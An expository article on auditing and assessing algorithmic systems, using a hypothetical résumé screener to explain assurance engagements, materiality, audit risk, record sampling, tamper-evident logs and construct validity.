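# Algorithmic Audits and Assessments: Checking Claims about a Software System and Measuring Its Worth

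## The system examined, the examiner and the evidence

An algorithmic audit is an independent check of evidence about a software system against stated criteria. The auditor concludes whether a claim about the system is correct in the respects that matter, or whether the system meets a rule. An algorithmic assessment is a measurement or judgement of a system's quality, risk, impact or worth. Companies, regulators, academics and journalists carry out both on programs that rank job applicants, price loans or answer questions in plain language. They use the two words in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways.

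A hypothetical vendor sells employers a résumé screener that scores each application from 0 to 100 and passes everyone who scores 60 or more to a recruiter. The vendor tells buyers that the screener finds 75% of suitable applicants. By that claim, if 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them could do it well, the recruiter should see about 75 of those 100 and miss the other 25.

Whether the 75% claim is true is a separate question from whether the screener is worth using. A program that ignored the résumés and passed three in four applicants at random would also find 75% of the suited ones, on average. The vendor's claim would be true of that program, but no employer should pay for it. A screener can also be worth using when the claim about it is false. Suppose it actually finds 70% of the suited applicants, while a tired recruiter reading 1,000 résumés by hand finds only half. The employer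 may still want the screener. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) similarly separates reliability from harm, with the example of a power plant that produces steadily while it pollutes its surroundings.

### From component to organisation

"The screener" can mean several things. At the smallest scale, it means a set of components, such as the parser that turns a PDF into plain text and the model that learned from records of past hiring to turn text into a score. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI system" for one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. The screener, in this sense, is the parser, the model, the cut-off of 60 and the page on which the recruiter sees the results. A wider view also includes the system's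 users, here the recruiter and the applicants. The vendor is the organisation that decides what to test, which version to ship and what to tell buyers.

The 75% is a claim about the whole software system. Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 may well let more suited applicants through, even if the model stays the same. The claim does not cover the system together with its users. If the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring résumés, those can include at most 20 of the 100 suited applicants, however many the software passed on.

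Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, widens the scope in the same way for a credit score. An examiner can ask whether the score reflects a borrower's risk of default, whether it works when loan officers use it and applicants may try to game it, or whether it distorts lending as a whole and discriminates against disadvantaged groups. People tend to pick the level they were trained to examine. Engineers look at the software and how its designers built it, while lawyers and policy-makers look at the company and at results across a population. They can then argue for a long time without noticing that they are talking about different objects.

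Kroll uses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in June 1996, as a cautionary case. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, the backup copy of a subroutine crashed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The active copy was running the same computation and crashed almost at once. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real deviation from the flight path and swung the nozzles to their limit, and the strain tore the boosters off. The engineers had reused the code from Ariane 4, where they had left that conversion unprotected to save computing effort. A reviewer who checked the subroutine against the needs of Ariane 4 might have found little wrong with it. Several teams could have caught the problem on Ariane 5, but each kept to its own part of the work.

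Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this sort of mistake an abstraction error, in which the examiner looks at a part, or at a simplified stand-in, and draws a conclusion about the whole. They write about companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, but their examples apply easily to a screener. A vendor may sell several versions and offer the best-behaved one for examination. An employer may change a setting a week after the examiner leaves. Parts that each pass a check may misbehave together. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the right level for confident conclusions about risk. The 75% claim doesn't strictly need that much, since an examiner can check it by running the software at its usual cut-off on a good sample of applicants. But the examiner has to look at the organisation to learn whether the version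 tested is the version on sale, or whether the vendor ran five tests and published the best.

### Claims, criteria and specifications

A claim is a statement about a system, and someone must be answerable for that statement. The vendor is answerable for the 75% figure. It would also be answerable for a claim that a safeguard exists, such as telling buyers that a person reviews every rejection. A criterion is the rule, specification or threshold that the examiner checks against.

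To check the 75% figure, the examiner first has to define how to judge whether an applicant is suited, which is harder than it looks. Managers' ratings of new staff exist only for people the employer hired, so they cannot show how many suited applicants it turned away. A panel could instead read a sample of all the résumés, but the claim would then be about agreement with the panel. The examiner also has to decide which jobs and applicants count, and whether 74% would be close enough. That last decision depends on materiality, the size or kind of error that could reasonably change a buyer's decision.

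A specification states precisely what the system should do. The law-review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll and colleagues, treats it as a set of invariants, facts about a program's behaviour that hold whatever input the program receives. In one of its examples, which fits the screener well, a job-screening program may take in each applicant's gender to keep statistics but may not use it to decide who passes. If changing only the gender between two runs changed the decision, that would prove a breach, provided nothing else in the program varies from run to run. The 75%, by contrast, is a rate across a population of applicants, so no single rejected candidate refutes it, and the evidence has to come from a sample.

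Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, or that a claim about it is true. Validation is checking that the specification captures what people need from the system. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the distinction as two questions, "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) repeats these questions and places verification and validation in the usual sequence of software testing. Tests of individual components, combined components and the complete system are verification, because each compares the program with a written description at that level. Acceptance testing, in which users check the finished program against their needs, is validation.

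Suppose the vendor's specification requires the model to rank applicants as the employer's managers ranked them in the past. An examiner can verify that the model does this. But if those managers gave low rankings to capable people with gaps in their work history, the model will too, while still meeting its specification.

Boehm's questions are a little too coarse. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) cites authors who split each in two, because written requirements need checking as well as finished systems. For the screener, an examiner might ask whether a requirement is clear enough to test, whether the program meets it, whether it states what the employer needs, and whether the program actually helps the employer. A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

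Kroll stresses a further difficulty with machine learning, which developers often use where they cannot easily write the rule down. Because the rule takes shape during training, engineers and policy-makers do not scrutinize it as they would a rule they had drafted themselves. Nobody at the vendor wrote down what makes an applicant suitable. An examiner can still verify claims about the model, such as its hit rate or whether gender affects its results, but has no written rule to check it against.

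### Who examines

A first-party examiner, such as the vendor's own test team, belongs to the organisation that built the system. A second-party examiner is outside that organisation but has a business tie to it. Examples include an employer who tries the screener on old applications before buying it and a consultancy that the vendor pays for a report. Their interests are opposed, since the employer wants to find faults before signing and the consultancy would like another contract from the vendor. A third-party examiner is outside the organisation and has no business tie to it. Regulators, journalists and academics are usually third-party examiners.

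The term "third-party auditor" is not used consistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third-party auditors it does not hire. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, to include auditors whom the examined company may itself pay. They therefore ask for safeguards, including disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and company, and research into other ways of funding audits. Readers of a "third-party audit" should therefore check who paid for it.

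More independent auditors often have less access to the system. Raji and colleagues note that a company's internal auditors can study training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets, while outsiders may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Brundage and colleagues found the same pattern among outside evaluators of the most capable AI models at the end of 2025. The pattern results from contracts and law, and a regulator with the right powers, or a buyer with enough leverage, can get access and remain independent.

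### Two sources of the word "audit"

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the practice from official examinations of spoken accounts in Roman times, through medieval checks on the honesty of people who handled public or private money, to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders could not watch the managers who ran their companies, so an outsider checked the books for them.

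Software engineering adopted this pattern. IEEE 1028, a standard for software reviews and audits from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, treats an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans, specifications and procedures. A "product" here is often a document, and the standard's 32 examples include contracts, plans and test data as well as delivered software. The auditor checks conformity, and a mediocre program can still conform to every document it is checked against.

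The other source is the social-science field test. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document discrimination. These groups had no civil-rights statutes to enforce and had to rely on persuasion. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which people went through the actual process of seeking a home. The tests showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country.

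Later researchers often used written applications instead of people. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending each employer four fictitious résumés. They gave similar résumés white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Mökander reports that those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback. An auditor can test the screener in almost the same way, by sending it matched résumés and comparing the scores.

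An auditor of accounts starts from a written rule and needs the company's cooperation to see the books, while a field tester starts from a suspicion about behaviour and runs a test that works best if the employer does not know about it. Mökander adds that professional auditors aim to reassure, whereas many field testers have set out to expose injustice. A gap in callbacks is a measurement, and it becomes part of an audit in the accountant's sense once someone compares it with a rule, such as a legal limit on differences between groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) finds both senses in current writing on algorithms, where "audit" can mean a check of compliance or a targeted test for something like bias. Much of the later disagreement over definitions comes from this double meaning.

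### Access and method

Access is how much of the system the examiner can see. With black-box access, the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can see the internals: the code, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values a model computes as it processes an input). With grey-box access, the examiner sees only some of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the system, such as training data, development records, internal test results and staff, although Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access.

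The examiner's method, meaning what they do with that access, can be static or dynamic. In a static examination, the examiner studies code, weights, data or documents without running the system. In a dynamic examination, the examiner runs the system or watches it run, and studies what it does. Each kind of access allows both methods.

| | Static: the system does not run | Dynamic: the system runs |
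|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | Compare last year's stored résumés with the decisions on file for them | Submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores |
| **White-box access** | Read the code to see whether the gender field feeds into the score | Run a résumé with and without a gap in employment and record which activations change |

The stored decisions are hard to classify because the screener had to run to produce them, but the examiner only reads a file. Since the examiner cannot choose the inputs, they cannot tell from the file how the screener would treat kinds of applicants who did not apply last year.

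Black-box testing is dynamic, because feeding inputs to a system means running it, but dynamic testing can also be done with the internals visible, as when an engineer steps through the screener with a debugger. The difference matters when an employer negotiates an examination, because a vendor can agree to "dynamic testing" without agreeing to let anyone look inside. A vendor can also hand over the source code without letting anyone run it with the weights and cut-off that employers use.

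## Audits: checking a claim against evidence

An employer thinking of buying the résumé screener can't easily check whether it picks out 75% of suitable applicants, because that would take a large set of old applications, people to judge them and the vendor's cooperation. The employer can instead rely on someone else's check. Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. An auditor gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion that gives other people more confidence in a claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out accountants' general rules for claims other than past financial results. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used by accountants in many countries. The examples in *ISAE 3000* include sustainability reports and compliance with a law, and the same rules can also fit a claim about software.

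### The parts of an engagement

An audit needs at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the auditor examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. According to The Open Group's *Assurance and Audit*, a guide for people who manage corporate computing, perhaps the most important rule is that the auditor can't be the responsible party or an intended user.

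| Part | In an audit of the screener |
|---|---|
| **Responsible party** | The vendor, which answers for the screener and for the 75% figure |
| **Auditor** | An outside firm with no stake in the sale |
| **Intended users** | Employers deciding whether to buy |
| **Subject matter** | How well the screener picks out suitable applicants |
| **Claim** | "The screener finds 75% of suitable applicants" |
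| **Criteria** | A written definition of a suitable applicant, the jobs covered, the cut-off of 60 and the method of counting |
| **Evidence** | Résumés, scores, a panel's ratings, logs, interviews with staff |
| **Conclusion** | A written opinion on whether the 75% figure is free of material error |

The job applicants are not intended users here, although the screener affects them most. An auditor could include them, but when a report may have many kinds of reader, the IAASB allows the auditor to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests. Auditors will usually write a vendor's audit for buyers.

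The claim is somebody's measurement of the subject matter against the criteria. The auditor looks for a misstatement, which is a difference between the reported measurement and the correct one under the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the responsible party, measures the subject matter and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does both.

The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria that omit how many unsuitable applicants the screener lets through are incomplete. They could mislead a buyer even if the vendor applies them perfectly, because random selection could also achieve the vendor's 75%. Reliable criteria give different auditors reasonably similar results, which "suitable" won't do until someone writes down how to judge it. The IAASB's example is customer satisfaction, which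 one firm might measure by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases within three months. If the criteria are weak or missing, the Open Group prefers to call the work advice.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. More evidence doesn't necessarily make up for poor quality. For example, ten thousand ratings from a panel that marks down people with gaps in their work history would still not measure what the audit is meant to check.

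An accountant auditing a hiring model may need help from an outside expert. The IAASB permits this, but the auditor must check the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the expert's field well enough to evaluate the work, and take responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

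### Reasonable and limited assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of approving a materially false claim to a low level and then gives an opinion, such as "the vendor's figure of 75% is correct in all material respects". In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and words the conclusion negatively, for example "nothing has come to our attention that suggests the figure is materially wrong". A buyer could easily read the two conclusions as equivalent.

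For limited assurance on the screener, an auditor might interview the vendor's data scientists and see whether the hit rate they report for each quarter fits the trend. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also examine how the vendor prepares and checks the figure, then recalculate the rate from a sample of applications.

Under the IAASB's standard, limited assurance ranges from just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB does not ordinarily expect auditors to put a number on the level, so it requires the report to summarise what the auditor did. A buyer can learn more from that summary than from the word "limited". Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, AI Assurance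 Levels, for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

An auditor can't use limited assurance to avoid an awkward finding. If they come to believe that the 75% figure may be materially wrong, they have to investigate until the matter is settled. An auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance also can't switch to limited assurance because the evidence ran short. If a qualified conclusion, one with a stated exception, would not be enough to warn users, the auditor has to decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

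### What "materially correct" allows

A claim can be wrong and still be materially correct. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 320* (2010), which covers company accounts, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions users make based on the accounts. The test for other claims is almost the same. Suppose the vendor claims that the screener finds 75% of suitable applicants, but a careful count shows that it finds 73.8%. The claim is false, but the auditor can still approve it if no sensible buyer would act differently over 1.2 percentage points.

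The auditor, not the vendor, sets the threshold, using professional judgement about what the intended users need as a group. Ordinarily no single buyer sets it either, so it may not suit an employer with unusual needs. For example, a hospital that receives only a handful of suitable applications for a surgeon's post might care about an error that a supermarket chain would ignore. The auditor assumes that users know something about the subject and read the report with reasonable care. The threshold is the same for reasonable and limited assurance because it depends on what users need to know, not on how thoroughly the auditor checks.

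Quantitative materiality concerns the size of an error. Financial auditors often start from a percentage of a familiar total. The IAASB gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation. The manufacturer's threshold would be $500,000 if it earned $10 million before tax. The IAASB treats these percentages as starting points for judgement. The UK's Financial Reporting Council publishes its own edition of the standard, *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), which it last updated in September 2025.

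For the screener, the auditor might decide that an error of 3 percentage points would matter to buyers. Several smaller errors could still add up to more than that. For example, counting some successful applicants twice might add 1 point to the vendor's hit rate, leaving out résumés that the parser could not read might add 1.5, and using a slightly generous panel might add 1, for a total of 3.5 points. Auditors therefore plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, to leave room for small errors and for errors they never find.

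A strict threshold also takes a larger sample to check. To estimate a rate near 75% to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about 800 suitable applicants. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 7,200.

Qualitative materiality concerns the kind of error. Suppose the vendor claims that a person reviews every rejection, and the auditor finds that staff reviewed 997 out of 1,000. Three lapses on a busy afternoon might not matter to anyone's decision. They would matter much more if a manager had switched off the review on purpose, or if the law required a review in those three cases. The IAASB's factors for an auditor to consider include intent, compliance with the law and the number of people affected.

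This approach has two weaknesses for anyone who wants an audit to protect applicants. First, the IAASB accepts that auditors of accounts can't practicably design tests to find errors that are material only because of their nature. Auditors instead weigh the nature of the errors they find, so a rare but serious fault in software may go unnoticed. Second, materiality depends on the users' decisions. If the parser garbles names written with certain accents and the screener then rejects one applicant in 500 for no good reason, the hit rate barely changes and buyers may not care. The auditor considers how many people are affected, but their interests don't set the threshold unless the auditor treats them, or someone acting for them, as users.

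### The audit risk model

How much evidence an auditor needs depends partly on how likely the claim was to be wrong in the first place. Auditors often express the relationship as a product:

**AR = IR × CR × DR**

The terms come from the IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, supports the IAASB's work. Applied to the screener, they mean:

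- Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor approves a materially false claim.
- Inherent risk (IR) is the risk that the claim would be materially false if the vendor had no checks of its own.
- Control risk (CR) is the risk that the vendor's checks fail to prevent or correct such an error.
- Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's tests then miss it.

The auditor can choose only the last of these, by doing more or better work. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The vendor has every reason to flatter its product, and suitability is hard to measure, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 80%. A second team at the vendor recounts the results, but not very carefully, so the auditor puts control risk at 50%. The tests can then have a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50), or 12.5%:

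**5% = 80% × 50% × 12.5%**

Of 1,000 such claims, 800 would be materially false without any checks by the vendors. The vendors catch and correct half of these, leaving 400. The auditors catch seven in eight of those and miss 50, which is 5% of the original 1,000. If the vendors had no useful checks, control risk would be 100%, and the auditors would need stronger evidence because they could miss only 6.25% of the errors to stay at 5%.

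A buyer who reads a favourable report might instead want to know what share of approved claims are false. In this example, if auditors never reject a sound claim, they approve 600 sound claims and 50 false ones, so the share is about 7.7%. IFAC leaves the risk of rejecting a sound claim out of audit risk because it considers that risk usually insignificant.

*AS 2315* is the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. It splits detection risk into the risk that comparisons of trends and similar procedures miss an error and the risk that the detailed test of a sample misses it. To keep detection risk at 12.5% when the comparisons would miss half of the errors in the screener's figures, the sample test can miss at most 25% (50% × 25% = 12.5%).

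These percentages are less exact than they look. IFAC treats the assessment of risk as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement, and the PCAOB warns that its model does not include every factor. Multiplying the percentages also requires the 12.5% to be the chance of missing an error that the vendor has already missed, and such errors may be harder to detect. If the vendor and the auditor both rely on the same panel to decide who is suitable, both will miss a bias in the panel, and the auditor's real detection risk for that error is close to 100%.

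### Testing a sample of records

Much of the evidence for a claim about software comes from logs. Suppose the vendor calculated its hit rate from a log that lists a score and a decision for each application. The employers have their own files, including the notice each applicant received. An auditor draws 149 decision records at random from the employers' files, compares each with the vendor's log and finds that they all match.

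If 2% of records were mismatched, each random record would match with probability 0.98, and all 149 would match with probability 0.98^149, or about 0.049. A higher mismatch rate would make a perfect sample even less likely. An auditor who finds no mismatches can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. If the rate were 2% or more, this method would wrongly put it below 2% less than 5% of the time. A sample of 148 would be slightly too small, because 0.98^148 is just above 0.05.

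The size of the log hardly matters unless the log is very small, so 149 records are enough for 50,000 decisions or five million. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items and concludes that the risk of a true deviation rate above 5% is acceptably low.

One mismatch changes the result considerably. The auditor now needs the rate *p* at which a sample of 149 would contain no more than one mismatch only 5% of the time:

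**(1 − p)^149 + 149p(1 − p)^148 = 0.05**

With one mismatch in a sample of 149, the 95% upper bound on the true mismatch rate is about 3.1%. Only 0.7% of the sample failed to match, but the auditor can no longer rule out a true rate of 2%. An auditor who wanted to allow for one mismatch should have planned a sample of 236. Adding another 87 records after seeing the mismatch is not equivalent, because a log that failed the first test could still pass. A log with a true mismatch rate of 2% would then pass about 7.5% of the time.

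A sample drawn from the vendor's log can't reveal applications that the vendor deleted from it. For the same reason, the PCAOB says an auditor looking for unrecorded sales should start from shipping documents, not from the list of recorded sales. The PCAOB also tells auditors who are testing whether a company follows its own controls that they should ordinarily count an item they can't test as a deviation. By that rule, one lost file among the 149 could raise the bound to 3.1%.

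Even a sample with no mismatches does not prove the vendor's claim. The mismatch rate could still be just under 2%, which would mean almost 20 wrong records among 1,000 applications. Suppose only 100 of those applications come from suitable applicants, and the log shows that 75 of the 100 passed. If the screener actually rejected almost 20 of those 75, the true hit rate is just over 55%. To rule this out, the auditor would have to draw a separate sample from the suitable applicants. A small sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, a random sample of 149 has only about a 1.5% chance of including a single case.

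### Records an auditor can rely on

The arithmetic assumes that nobody has falsified the records. If the vendor can edit its log and supplies the files that the auditor compares it with, 149 matches show only that the vendor's files agree with each other. Auditors may not notice that files have been falsified. IFAC allows them to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and does not expect them to be experts in authentication. It also acknowledges that people who work together to falsify documents may deceive a careful auditor.

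Decision records therefore need to be faithful and tamper-evident before an auditor can conclude much from them. A faithful log includes every application and shows the score the screener gave, along with the version and cut-off in use at the time. In a tamper-evident log, any later change leaves a trace that an outsider can detect. A common method is to attach a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from the entry and the hash before it. Changing an old entry alters its hash and every hash that follows. If the vendor sends the latest hash to an outside party each evening, it can't rewrite earlier entries without producing hashes that don't match the outside party's copy.

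A hashed log can still contain false entries. It may record "reviewed by a person" whenever an employee clicks a button, even if the employee never opened the résumé. The auditor needs independent evidence, such as records of which files the employee opened and for how long. To check a score, the auditor can run the stored version of the screener on the stored résumé and see whether it gives the score in the log. This works only if the vendor kept the right version and the program gives the same résumé the same score each time.

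Before accepting the job, an auditor should check whether they can expect to obtain enough evidence, because the IAASB makes this a precondition of any assurance engagement. If the vendor kept no record of last year's reviews, an auditor may be unable to confirm that the reviews took place, even if the vendor is honest.

### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt the accountants' model to software. They propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other framework. The auditor checks the system against a list of conditions, all of which it must meet, and each condition is specific enough that the available evidence can show whether it is met. The conditions are public, the auditors have standard training and accreditation,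 and at least part of the result is public too. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits. This work gives them practical experience but also an interest in seeing audits spread.

The auditor first learns how the system works through interviews or a questionnaire. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the documents are truthful, for example by reading official communication logs or watching an employee repeat a calculation. The published report gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome, and the auditor's opinion. A certificate then records whether the system passed.

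Lam and colleagues have used this procedure for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law explicitly requires at least a statistical comparison of how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Lam and colleagues also ask the company to justify the choices behind the statistics, such as whether "selected" means getting an interview or getting the job. They require a written assessment of the risks, and someone at the company who is accountable for the risk of bias and has enough influence to change the product.

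They defend the extra criteria with the example of a hiring tool that shows candidates in pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague who checks the statistics, because comparing pass rates might not reveal it. The same would be true of the screener if recruiters read only the 20 highest-scoring résumés.

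A criterion audit can use direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, or indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor examines their quality. Lam and colleagues think direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they build their procedure on indirect verification. It saves effort when a company already has an internal audit team, and it keeps auditors from certifying the rigor of tests they designed and ran themselves.

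That is a reasonable worry, but indirect verification also has an independence problem, since the company chooses which tests to submit. Lam and colleagues allow auditors to combine the two approaches, and the screener seems to need both. An auditor can test the 75% figure directly by running the screener on applications the vendor has never seen. The claim that a person reviews every rejection is about what employees did last year, so the auditor has to verify it from records and interviews.

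### How far the analogy with accounts holds

Rahman, in *Algorithmic audits*, draws on experience as a chartered accountant to argue for the analogy with financial audits. Technology companies often refuse outside scrutiny, saying it would expose trade secrets. But financial auditors already read payrolls, board minutes and other confidential papers, and publish an opinion generally less than two pages long. A legal duty of confidentiality makes this possible, and Rahman sees no reason it could not do the same for audits of algorithms. Lam and colleagues point out that the European Union's audit rules under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, already use accountants' categories of inherent, control and detection risk.

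The criteria are harder to transfer. An auditor of accounts can look up detailed rules on how a company should report its debts. There are no comparable rules for what makes a hiring program fair, and experts disagree about how to define fairness mathematically. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women are suitable. A program that passes 75% of the suitable people in each group, and nobody else, will pass 150 men and 75 women. The pass rate is the same for suitable men and suitable women, but it is 15% for all the men and only 7.5% for all the women. An auditor could check a claim about either comparison, but can't check the claim that the program is "fair" until someone decides which comparison to use.

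Rahman accepts that people still have to agree on the purpose of algorithmic audits, their principles and how to choose sample sizes. They also haven't settled what it means to pass one. Financial auditors choose among four defined types of opinion, but Lam and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Accountants also have a common unit, so they can add up errors in dollars and compare the total with profit. Algorithm auditors have no obvious way to add a wrongly rejected applicant to a leaked résumé. An organisation's size is also a worse guide to how thorough an algorithm audit should be than it is for a financial audit. New Zealand lets smaller non-profit organisations choose a review, which gives less assurance than a full audit, because less money is at risk. Rahman argues against doing the same for algorithms, since a small platform can gravely harm a few people, and concludes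 that smaller organisations would need outside funding for their audits.

The contrast with accounting is partly one of degree. IFAC acknowledges that some figures in accounts, especially estimates, have a range of acceptable values that more auditing cannot narrow. Accountants handle this with rules for making and disclosing estimates, and the makers of hiring software could develop similar ones.

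In the meantime, auditors can work on the parts of a system for which good criteria exist. The IAASB allows an engagement to cover a single aspect of a subject, although the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. An auditor could give an opinion on the screener's hit rate under a written definition of suitability, or on the accuracy of its log, without taking a position on fairness. A buyer would still have to decide whether the product is any good. Similarly, IFAC states explicitly that an opinion on a company's accounts is not an assurance of how efficiently or effectively its managers have run it.

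## Assessments: measuring what a system is worth

An employer who trusts an audited hit rate of 75% still needs an assessment to decide whether to buy the screener. Assessment is difficult partly because "value" can mean either a measured quantity or worth to someone. The screener's hit rate has a value of 75% in the first sense, but that hit rate could be worth a great deal to a supermarket chain that receives 50,000 applications a year and almost nothing to a bakery that receives five.

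People who evaluate schools, drugs and public programmes have terms for different kinds of value. In *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1999) defines evaluation as the systematic determination of merit, worth or significance. Merit is how good something is of its kind. Worth is how much good it does for particular people, given what they need and what it costs them. A fast and accurate screener has merit even if the bakery has no use for it. Significance is how much something matters beyond its immediate setting.

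Scriven argues that an evaluator usually has to combine factual premises with value premises to reach a conclusion about worth. "The screener finds 15 more suitable applicants than our recruiters do" is a factual premise. "Finding those 15 matters more than treating two groups of applicants alike" is a value premise, and testing the software cannot establish it. It might come from the law, professional standards, ethics or a study of what the people affected need.

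To judge a system's worth from measurements, an assessor has to choose a property, define a measure of it, and test whether the measure captures the property. The assessor then compares the system with an alternative and weighs the gains against the losses.

### Choosing what to measure

The vendor chose the property in the 75% claim, and presumably built the product to do well on it. In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven argues against judging a programme by whether it reached its own goals. The goals may be too low or have little to do with what people need, and a programme that reaches them may still cost far too much or have side effects that outweigh its success. Shoppers judge a product by their own needs rather than by what its maker intended.

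Random selection would also meet the vendor's goal, but it would leave the recruiter with 750 résumés to read. An employer therefore also needs to know how many unsuitable applicants the screener lets through, what it costs, and how it treats the people it rejects.

*The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (Scriven, 2000) distinguishes criteria of merit from indicators of merit, which are easier to measure and so tempting to use instead. Accuracy and a readable dial are criteria for a wristwatch because they are part of what "a good watch" means. A famous brand name is an indicator, something that may go along with a good watch, but Scriven thinks some very expensive watches do badly on the criteria. For the screener, finding suitable people is a criterion, and a long list of well-known customers is an indicator. Scriven warns that people learn to fake an indicator once they know that evaluators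 rely on it, and adds that nobody can fake a criterion. A vendor can't fake finding suitable people, but it can fake the records that an assessor would use to check.

### Testing whether the measure captures the property

Suppose the assessor counts an applicant as suitable if at least two of three experienced recruiters, reading separately, would interview them. That measure is usable, but it isn't suitability itself. Suitability is what social scientists call a construct, an abstraction that people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct.

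Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from software come from a mismatch between what a system is meant to measure and what it actually measures. They discuss a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and they used the cost of care to measure need. But patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, so the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still have chosen the wrong patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

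Before asking about validity, an assessor can ask whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year. A measure can also be reliable but wrong, like a screener that always gives the same low score to people with career gaps.

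Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which translate into questions about the screener's score:

| Aspect | Question about the score |
|---|---|
| **Face validity** | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the job? |
| **Content validity** | Does the score reflect everything that makes someone suitable, and nothing else? |
| **Convergent validity** | Does it agree with another sound measure, such as a supervised work test? |
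| **Discriminant validity** | Does it follow something it shouldn't, such as how polished the writing is? |
| **Predictive validity** | Does it predict related facts that the developers didn't build in, such as how fast new staff learn the job? |
| **Hypothesis validity** | Does it fit what people have good reason to believe, for example that relevant experience usually helps? |
| **Consequential validity** | What happens to applicants and employers when people act on the scores? |

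Validity is a matter of degree, so an assessor shouldn't expect a system to fully satisfy all seven criteria. Convergent validity is also easy to misread. Two screeners trained on the same managers' ratings will probably agree, but their agreement is no evidence that either one identifies suitable people.

Researchers have begun to run such tests on screeners built from large language models. Known right answers were lacking, so Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a dataset of résumés for comparison. Many models did not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate, and they often picked one of two equally qualified candidates when they should have declined to choose. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) distinguishes whether a screener ranks candidates in the intended order of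 competence from whether its decision stays the same after irrelevant changes to how a résumé presents the same facts. Models that did better on the first did not necessarily do better on the second. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small and no longer new, so the scores may not carry over to current products. The distinction still applies to those products, so a buyer should ask about both properties.

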